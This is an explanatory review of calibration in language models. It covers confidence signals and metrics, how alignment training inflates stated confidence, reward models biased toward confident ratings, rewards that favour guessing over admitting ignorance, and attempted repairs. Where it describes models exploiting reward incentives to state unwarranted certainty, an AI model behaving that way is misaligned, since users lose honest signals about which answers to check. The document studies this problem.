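# Whether fine-tuning after alignment can give language models lasting, calibrated confidence

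## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated, and for that to last?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It can also answer questions and give a confidence for each answer. The model is calibrated if those confidences match how often its answers are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

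Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one of them gives low confidence to its likely errors, that model is far more useful, because its users know which answers to check. The two authors also checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

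Chat models tend to state more confidence than their accuracy warrants, and this overconfidence grows during the training that makes them helpful and safe. In one model in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.017 to 0.264. Further training can close much of the gap on test questions. Whether the improvement lasts is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "calibrated" and "lasts" mean.

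### The stages of training

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model through methods that include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce target outputs, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass an automatic check, as in mathematics or code.

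Alignment training is the use of these methods to make a model helpful and safe. Post-alignment fine-tuning is any training after that, such as adapting a chat model to medical records or teaching it to report its confidence.

A model calibrated today will probably be trained further, and that training will change the weights its confidence comes from. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes development as a sequence of stages, each starting from the saved weights of the one before. Its developers added a final round of SFT to cover software formats that the model handled badly. They gave their small models another brief stage because long training on multi-step tasks had left them prone to repetitive loops. Commercial developers also keep revising their preference data, safety policies and reward models, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats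 RLHF as an ongoing process.

### Where confidence can be read

A calibration study needs a confidence for every answer, and there are several places to get one. The most direct is the model's own arithmetic. If *x* is the question and *y* an answer of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}),$$

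the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in view of the tokens before it. Long answers get small products, so researchers often take the *T*-th root: three tokens at 0.9 each have a product of 0.73 and a length-normalised probability of 0.9. In a multiple-choice test the probability of the answer letter is enough. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, use another variant. They ask the model whether it knows the answer and compute P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) from the probabilities of the two replies. All of these are token-probability confidence.

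Most users see verbalised confidence rather than those probabilities. The model states it as a number or through words such as "probably" and "I am not sure". A prompt can elicit a number on almost any task, but the number changes with the prompt's wording. Models often use hedging words unprompted, but scoring them requires deciding what probability a word like "probably" stands for. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that verbalised confidence also conflates whether the model carries information about its own uncertainty with whether its words express that information accurately.

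Researchers can instead put the same question to the model repeatedly and measure how far the answers agree, which gives the model's output consistency. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, draw ten answers per question. If the commonest answer turns up six times, the score is 0.6. For multiple-choice questions no sampling is necessary. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, compute consistency from the probabilities that the model assigns to the *M* options:

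$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j .$$

*H* is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the options. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads the probability evenly and 1 when it puts all of it on one option. A model can be consistently wrong. For example, if it puts a probability of 0.97 on a wrong option and 0.01 on each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its chance of answering correctly is 0.01.

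A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing the text) instead of its output. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the coefficients on questions for which they already know how the model performs.

These signals can disagree about the same answer, and researchers have not agreed on how to rank them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated numbers were better calibrated than sampled probabilities, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement among samples worked better. It finds that the best signal can change with the measurement method, even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model is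 calibrated therefore means little unless it specifies the signal. The timing of the measurement also matters. Yax and colleagues measure confidence before the model answers, while Steyvers and colleagues measure it together with the answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration depends on the size of the confidence numbers. Discrimination is how well those numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, which depends only on their order. The usual measures of both need only a confidence $\hat p_i$ and a label $y_i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) for each of *N* answers.

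Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

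$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In the form that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives, with $C^+$ the confidence of a randomly drawn right answer and $C^-$ that of a randomly drawn wrong one,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-) .$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

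Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and gets four right, and five at 60% confidence and gets two right. Accuracy is 0.8 in the 90% bin, a gap of 0.1, and 0.4 in the 60% bin, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

For the Brier score, a right answer at 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225.

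The AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer in 2, and the two tie in 10. Ties count half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

Now keep the ten answers and change only the confidences:

| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
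| 90% on five, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Lowering 90% to 80% and 60% to 40% removes the whole calibration error and leaves the AUROC where it was, since the order of the answers is the same. Attaching 60% to everything, which is simply the overall accuracy, also brings the ECE to zero, but now every pair is a tie. By the Brier score this perfectly calibrated model is the worst of the three, worse even than the overconfident original. The reason is that the Brier score mixes several things. When all answers in a bin share one confidence, it splits exactly into

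$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{acc}_m - \text{acc})^2}_{\text{separation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{difficulty}} ,$$

where acc without a subscript is the overall accuracy. For the original confidences that comes to 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240. The constant model has no miscalibration to pay for, but it earns nothing for separation.

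The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *q* = *p*. This makes it attractive as a training target.

Suppose the constant model were more accurate, giving 80% confidence to every answer and being right 80% of the time. All its answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.8, so the ECE is 0. Every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. A user learns how accurate the model is on average, but can't tell which answers are more likely to be right. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, lower than any in the table, but only because it gets more questions right. This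 makes Brier scores hard to compare between models of different accuracy.

Some current models come close to this case. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on attributing answers to authors by age. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of only 5.2 points. Across the six models, stated confidence predicted which model had produced it far better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

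A model can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a hypothetical model that outputs slightly more than 0.5 for every positive case and slightly less than 0.5 for every negative one. If the positive cases are right answers and the negative cases are wrong ones, the model's AUROC is 1, but its confidence is off by about 0.5 on every answer. The ECE may not show this error. If half the answers are right and both confidence values fall in the same bin, that bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the gap between them is zero. This is an extreme case of the sensitivity to binning that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about.

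Measurements on real models also show better calibration without better discrimination, though less dramatically. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe of one forecasting model with the probabilities the model stated. Their AUROCs were almost the same, about 0.76, but the ECE was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts that the model stated at 0.93 were correct 70% of the time. Training can also improve calibration much more than discrimination. Park and colleagues applied an existing calibration method to the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model. Its ECE fell from 73.3% to 2.1%, but its AUROC rose only from 60.1% to 64.0%. They point out that if a model's accuracy is 80%, cutting its confidence from 99% to 80% nearly eliminates the calibration error without helping it identify any mistakes. A large drop in ECE is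 therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge.

### Confidence by degrees

A model's stated confidence has to vary by degrees from question to question, whereas refusing a harmful request is closer to a yes-or-no behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse outright. A trainer can judge a refusal from a single example, but needs many answers to tell whether 70% was the right confidence. The right confidence also changes with the model's knowledge, so on the same question 90% may be right for a strong model and 40% for a weak one, and further training that changes what a model knows also changes how confident it should be.

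The contrast is not absolute. The OpenAI team later replaced refusal training with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so that a partial answer can earn partial credit. A yes-or-no decision can also depend on a graded quantity. Most methods for abstention, where a model declines to answer for lack of knowledge, compare a confidence estimate with a threshold, according to *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) applied this description to Google's Gemma 3 27B, which was told to abstain when its confidence was below a given threshold. When its confidence was 80%, Gemma was equally likely to abstain or answer at a threshold of about 53.5%. For a perfectly calibrated model, that threshold would have been 80%, so Gemma abstained too readily.

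Whether a model abstains shows only whether its confidence fell below the threshold, and a model can get better at abstaining without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Park and colleagues found this with R-Tuning, a method that teaches a model to answer questions within its knowledge and abstain from the rest. Average precision, the measure R-Tuning targets, rose from 14.7% to 92.8%. They also asked the model separately whether it knew each answer and scored the replies with *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory that compares how often the model says "yes" when its answer is right with how often it says "yes" when its answer is wrong. The model's *d′*, which would be 0 at chance, fell from 0.44 to −0.24.

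Yes-or-no self-reports can also look better than they are. On the same trivia questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time and replied "yes" 96% of the time. Like the constant 80% model, it gave almost the same reply every time, and because it was usually right, its replies matched its results on 91% of questions. That was the highest rate of three commercial models, although its *d′* was the lowest.

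### Three tests of durability

Durable calibration would have to pass three tests, which differ in what the experimenter changes.

In a transfer test, experimenters measure the same model's calibration on different kinds of questions. Steyvers and colleagues trained models to state confidence on academic, arithmetic and trivia questions, then tested them on medicine, law and common misconceptions. They tested new formats separately, by asking which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly. In a persistence test, experimenters train the model further for some other purpose, then measure its calibration again on the same questions.

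The remaining test is whether confidence depends on the model's own uncertainty. One way to check is to change what the model knows. Park and colleagues taught a small model facts about invented events, which it could not have seen before. They then trained it, using only ordinary trivia, to report whether it knew an answer. On the invented facts, its *d′* rose from 0.20 to 0.65, so its reports were somewhat related to what it had just learned.

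Success on one of these tests is a poor guide to success on the others. Even a model whose confidence depends on its own uncertainty has to convert that uncertainty into a number, and the right conversion differs between subjects. Steyvers and colleagues give the example of a hard benchmark on which an answer the model gives eight times out of ten might have only a 35% chance of being correct. A model that learns this rate will be underconfident on questions where such agreement usually means it is right. A similar mismatch may explain one of their results on a test of common misconceptions, where training made GPT-4.1-mini's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73) but moved its confidence levels further from its actual accuracy (ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18).

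Calibration can transfer without a model drawing on its own uncertainty, because a model can score well by learning to recognise questions that are hard for every model. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two large models to predict whether Llama3-70B would answer exam questions correctly. Llama3-70B itself predicted this with 77.6% accuracy, and the unrelated Qwen2.5-72B with 78.2%. An estimate that another model can make equally well may hold up across many subjects, but it will miss whatever is peculiar to the model being assessed.

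Persistence is separate from both, because testing a model on new questions doesn't show whether its calibration will survive a change to its weights. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) uses the term "calibration forgetting" for when a model keeps its capabilities through another round of training but loses its calibration. Developers who check only accuracy after an update would not notice the loss. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) found that the reliability of a model's uncertainty can degrade earlier and more sharply than its accuracy during fine-tuning.

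Persistence alone doesn't show much either. A model that states 80% confidence in every answer may keep doing so through any amount of later training. As long as it is right 80% of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) stays at zero and it passes a test for lasting calibration, even though its confidence never depended on the question. If the new training raises its accuracy to 90%, its ECE rises to 0.10 even though its stated confidence hasn't changed.

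## What does alignment training do to a model's calibration?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) contains the best-known measurement, which compares the pretrained GPT-4 with a version that had also been through RLHF. It uses part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each question, the researchers sorted the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D into bins, then plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The pretrained model's probabilities generally matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after RLHF.

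RLHF changed the model's confidence but hardly changed what it knew. On the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, the model scored about the same on average before and after RLHF. But the calibration finding covers only one model, one test and one measure of confidence, token probability. It doesn't show what happens to the confidence a model states in words.

*Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) repeated the comparison on open models such as Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, using five multiple-choice tasks and two error measures. ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy only for the option the model picks. Static calibration error (SCE) measures it for every option, so it also penalises misplaced confidence in the options the model doesn't pick. Confidence was extracted in three ways: summing the model's scores for all the tokens in an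 option's text, taking the lowest of those scores, or using the score of the option's letter alone.

Alignment training sometimes improved calibration as measured by ECE, which fell for OLMo-7B and Qwen-72B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and for Llama 3 8B on MMLU's humanities questions. In the same cases, SCE rose or barely changed. When Oh and Hwang used the lowest token score, even SCE improved in a few cases, by about 6% for Mistral-7B on two tasks. But when they combined SCE with the option letters, calibration got worse for every model on every task. They regard this pairing as the strictest, and it is also the closest to OpenAI's method, which used the probabilities of all four letters. The GPT-4 finding therefore holds for open models, but how well it holds depends on how one measures confidence.

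Calibration also worsened more in some models than in others, and the models' order was nearly the same on every task, with OLMo-7B always the worst affected and Qwen2-72B the least. Oh and Hwang attribute the variation between models to differences in alignment data and algorithms. Size may matter too, since Qwen2-72B was the largest model in the ranking.

### Why pretraining leaves a model calibrated

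Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over real texts *x*, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why this discourages systematic overconfidence. Let *A* be the set of all texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. The model gives the whole set a probability *p̂*(*A*), and real text falls into the set with frequency *p*(*A*). Now multiply the model's probability for everything in *A* by a factor *s*, and rescale so that the total is still 1. The loss becomes

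$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr), \qquad L'(1) = \hat p(A) - p(A).$$

If the model assigns the set a probability of 0.8 and the true frequency is 0.7, the slope is 0.1, so a slightly smaller *s* would lower the loss. A fully trained model should have no such easy improvement left, so the two numbers should be nearly equal. The argument covers a single threshold, as Kalai and colleagues point out, so it establishes less than a low ECE would.

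Rewarding correct answers favors different probabilities than cross-entropy does. Suppose option A is right 70% of the time on some type of two-option question, and the model cannot tell which times. Under cross-entropy, the model does best by giving A a probability of 0.7. If it instead earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and answers A with probability *q*, its expected reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. Maximizing this reward therefore raises the model's probability for A from 0.7 to 1, although the model has learned nothing new about the question.

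A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B fits this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examines the probability that a model gives to an answer's meaning, regardless of wording. It compares the pretrained model, a version with added SFT, and a version with both SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The first two, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. Preference training can also cause preference collapse, where a model leans towards one answer option regardless of the question.

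However, SFT can also harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the loss of calibration partly to instruction tuning, and some of it to the chat format. Instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user.

Some loss of calibration comes from making models produce fewer falsehoods, which developers want. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a pretrained model whose probabilities fit its training text will produce falsehoods, and that post-training reduces both the falsehoods and the calibration. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that answers "I don't know" instead fits the text less closely. Calibration in this sense is the match between a model's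 probabilities and the frequencies of texts, so the model's confidence in the birthdays it does state could still be accurate.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

In RLHF, developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to earn high scores from it, typically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models score a response higher merely because it comes with a high confidence rating. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and appended random confidence ratings that were either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

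Leng and colleagues gave the reward model ArmoRM two copies of each preferred response, one with a high confidence rating and one with a low rating. ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy higher in 2,884 cases and the low-confidence copy higher in 89. For rejected responses, the counts were 2,598 and 374. The ratings could also outweigh the content. Without ratings, ArmoRM scored the preferred response above the rejected one in 92% of pairs, but when the preferred response had a low rating and the rejected one a high rating, that share fell to 41%. A model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, was less biased, favouring the high-confidence copy about 60% of the time.

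PPO did not consistently worsen calibration, even though the bias favours higher stated confidence. Leng and colleagues measured the verbalised confidence of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B before and after PPO on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. ECE rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13. Most of the large falls came with higher accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy with reasoning rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was the sum of accuracy and ECE, or 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after, so the fall in ECE came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence.

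The result may be mixed partly because none of the prompts in this ordinary PPO run asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model had few ratings to favour. In a second run, Leng and colleagues used the same reward model but asked for a rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Llama's ECE was higher than after ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons, but Mistral's was higher in only 6 of 12, so the mechanism has clear support only in Llama.

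They proposed two repairs. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on pairs of identical responses, teaching it to favour the high rating on preferred responses and the low rating on rejected ones. On rejected responses, this cut the share of cases in which Llama's reward model favoured the high rating from 94% to 38%. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

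$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(c - 0.5), \qquad w = 2 .$$

Here *r̂* is the score of the response with its confidence rating removed, *r̄* is a running average of past scores, and *c* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward if the response scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

On the common-sense test CommonsenseQA, answered without reasoning, Llama's ECE was 0.046 after PPO-C and 0.173 after ordinary PPO. Its AUROC was 0.58 both times, so the confidence ratings fell without separating right answers from wrong ones any better. Another weakness is that the formula's adjustment is linear in *c*, so the model gets the most reward by stating 1 whenever it expects an above-average score and 0 otherwise. Unlike a proper scoring rule, the formula gives the model no incentive to state 0.7 when 0.7 is the true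 chance.

### Rewards that pay for lucky guesses

A reward for right answers does not favor confident wording, but it scores a lucky guess the same as solid knowledge. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under any grading that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

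They argue that benchmarks apply the same pressure to the whole field, because developers choose models by their scores. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit. A model that signals its uncertainty correctly will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination can offset this, and propose changing the main benchmarks instead. Each question would state a confidence target *t*, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects

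$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* > *t*. At a target of 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, and at 0.9 it costs 9.

This argument is about incentives and is not backed by a training experiment. It explains well why models guess when they should abstain, but it accounts less well for inflated confidence numbers. A grader that checks only the answer gives the same mark to "Paris, 30% sure" and "Paris, 99% sure", so it rewards neither accurate nor exaggerated confidence.

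### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often train this reasoning with RLVR. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared RLVR with SFT on three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 500 CommonsenseQA questions and tested on the rest, and also on OpenBookQA, a science test that the models had not trained on. Confidence was the probability of the decision token, the single token that gives the final choice. The smallest model's results, in percent, show the pattern:

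| Qwen3-1.7B | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.5 | 29.9 | 78.8 | 19.0 |
| After SFT | 68.6 | 7.4 | 79.2 | 4.6 |
| After RLVR | 73.7 | 24.4 | 86.2 | 11.5 |
| After RLVR with their repair | 73.7 | 16.0 | 88.3 | 5.3 |

RLVR raised accuracy more than SFT did, but SFT improved calibration far more. ECE fell somewhat under RLVR, but only by about as much as accuracy rose, so average confidence stayed near 98%. The starting model, which already reasoned before answering and had apparently been through alignment training, was as overconfident as the RLVR model, so RLVR did not create the overconfidence here.

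Yaldiz and colleagues then asked why RLVR fails to correct it. They drew 64 responses per question from each starting model. Between 95% and nearly 100% of the responses had a decision token with a probability above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces, and almost none of these were moderately confident. A reward based only on correctness also would not have favored such responses for their lower confidence.

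To find out where the certainty comes from, they replaced the model's reasoning on one question with reasoning from another question that led to a different label. The model chose the label that the new reasoning led to in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token again had a probability close to 1. By the time the model reaches that token, the reasoning already contains the answer, and the model copies it. The token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely that answer is to be right.

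This complicates the comparison with SFT. The SFT models learned to give the decision directly, without reasoning first, so they still made the choice at the decision token. Some of their advantage may come from leaving out the reasoning rather than from the training method. Yaldiz and colleagues propose keeping the reasoning and training the decision token separately, towards full probability when the answer is right and equal probability for every option when it is wrong. This cut the ECE by up to 9 percentage points compared with ordinary RLVR. Accuracy stayed close, though the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.7 points on CommonsenseQA.

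Confidence may be more informative elsewhere in the response than at the last token. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned by SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, one by reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, and one by on-policy distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher's token probabilities on the model's own attempts. According to *The Illusion of Certainty*, a model trained by on-policy distillation can inherit stated confidence near 1.0 from its teacher. Li and colleagues used the concentration of each model's next-token probabilities as a confidence score before, during and after the reasoning.

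The model's confidence was measured before it began reasoning, to test whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. The average AUROC was 0.59 for the original model, 0.53 after SFT, 0.64 after distillation and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, then, the model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. Its confidence still carried some information, since reversing the order would give an AUROC of 0.68.

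The SFT model's confidence during reasoning was the most useful for abandoning bad attempts early. On AIME 2024 competition problems, stopping low-confidence attempts raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% and used 30% of the tokens.

Once the reasoning was complete, selecting solutions by confidence helped only the reinforcement-learning model. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem and took a majority vote, first among all of them and then among the tenth in which the model was most confident. Using only the most confident tenth raised the reinforcement-learning model's average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. Late in its reasoning, the distilled model had become more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones.

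These are measures of discrimination rather than calibration, since the score is an average of log-probabilities and can't naturally be read as a chance of being right. The evidence also comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model and only from mathematics, and each of the two AIME tests has only 30 problems. Still, all three versions started from the same model and problems, and they differed sharply in where their confidence was informative. Researchers who measure confidence at only one point could easily conclude that a training method had destroyed the signal when the signal had moved.

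### The frontier models of late 2026

It is hard to say how far this applies to the strongest current models, because their developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine model reports newer than GPT-4's and found no calibration plots like the ones it contained. None of the seven main safety findings that open OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concerns calibration.

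Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model for factual hallucinations, accepting false premises, and contradicting its own beliefs under pressure (the MASK benchmark). *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic counts calibration as part of honesty and that this model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure. But a model can make fewer false statements because it has learned more facts or because it declines to answer more often, and neither requires its confidence to match its accuracy.

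Outside tests suggest that models have gained knowledge faster than they have learned to hold back when unsure. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis, scores a model's accuracy separately from how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining or admitting ignorance. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers. We would expect this pattern if training rewards guessing, though the test scores only the choice between answering and declining, and gives no calibration curve. The age-attribution test, in which DeepSeek V4's stated confidence barely varied, covers a single unusual task, so there are few public measurements of how well calibrated frontier models are on ordinary questions.

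### A lost signal or a distorted report

An overconfident model may still assign lower confidence to its likely errors than to its other answers, but report both on the wrong scale. It may also have lost the ability to tell them apart. Rescaling the confidence scores can fix only the first problem, so the number to track is AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from errors.

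Verbalised confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones even before human preferences were used in training, and ordinary PPO barely changed this. Averaged over the 24 comparisons by Leng and colleagues, AUROC was 0.560 before PPO and 0.555 after it. When the biased reward model did grade confidence ratings, Llama's average AUROC on questions answered without reasoning fell from 0.55 to 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

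A model may still have information about its errors even when its stated confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones well. Leng and colleagues also applied their repair to a Mistral model that had been through DPO. On GSM8K with reasoning, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.53 to 0.72, while accuracy rose only from 57% to 62%. The repair used pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no labels for which GSM8K answers the model would get right. The model probably already had some information about its errors that its ratings did not reflect, although it may have learned part of it during the repair.

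Reasoning models show how both descriptions can be true. If a model answers a question 64 times, reaching A in 45 attempts and B in 19, and gives its decision token a probability of 0.99 or higher every time, that probability carries almost no usable information about its uncertainty. The disagreement between attempts is still informative, since only 70% of them reached A. Alignment training has plainly distorted the confidence models report, and in some cases has left it with no information. None of these experiments looked at the model's internal activations, so they cannot show that the underlying uncertainty is gone.

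## Do aligned models still carry a usable signal of their own uncertainty?

Post-alignment fine-tuning is easier if the aligned model still has information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, because the model then only has to learn to report it. If alignment training has erased that information, fine-tuning has to rebuild it from examples of right and wrong answers, and the result would probably depend more on the subjects those examples cover.

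An overconfident model may have lost the information about its own uncertainty, or it may still contain that information but state confidence that doesn't reflect it. To find out which, researchers test whether the model's token probabilities, repeated answers or activations separate right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. If any of them does, the information is still there. Otherwise it may be lost, though a better measurement could still find it.

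### Early evidence from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, worked mainly with Anthropic's pretrained models, with up to 52 billion parameters. They had each model answer questions and then label its own answers true or false. Answers that a model rated more than 50% likely to be true were far more accurate than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Pretraining had therefore produced a signal of uncertainty that alignment training could preserve or destroy.

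They also made a quick check on models that had been through RLHF. The probabilities these models gave to multiple-choice options looked badly miscalibrated, but one adjustment largely repaired them on three different tests. A model computes a score $\ell_j$ for each option and converts the scores to probabilities by

$$p_j = \frac{e^{\ell_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k/T}},$$

where *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities. On a two-option question, a temperature of 2.5, the value that Kadavath and colleagues used, turns 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.90 into 0.71. The more confident answer stays the more confident one. Because they used the same temperature for every question, the repair added no information about individual questions. RLHF seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without scrambling it, although Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive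 reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could undo.

Aligned models do not always exaggerate their confidence so uniformly. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted a separate temperature for each token, which improved the calibration of RLHF models on three benchmarks by 10 to 50% compared with earlier methods.

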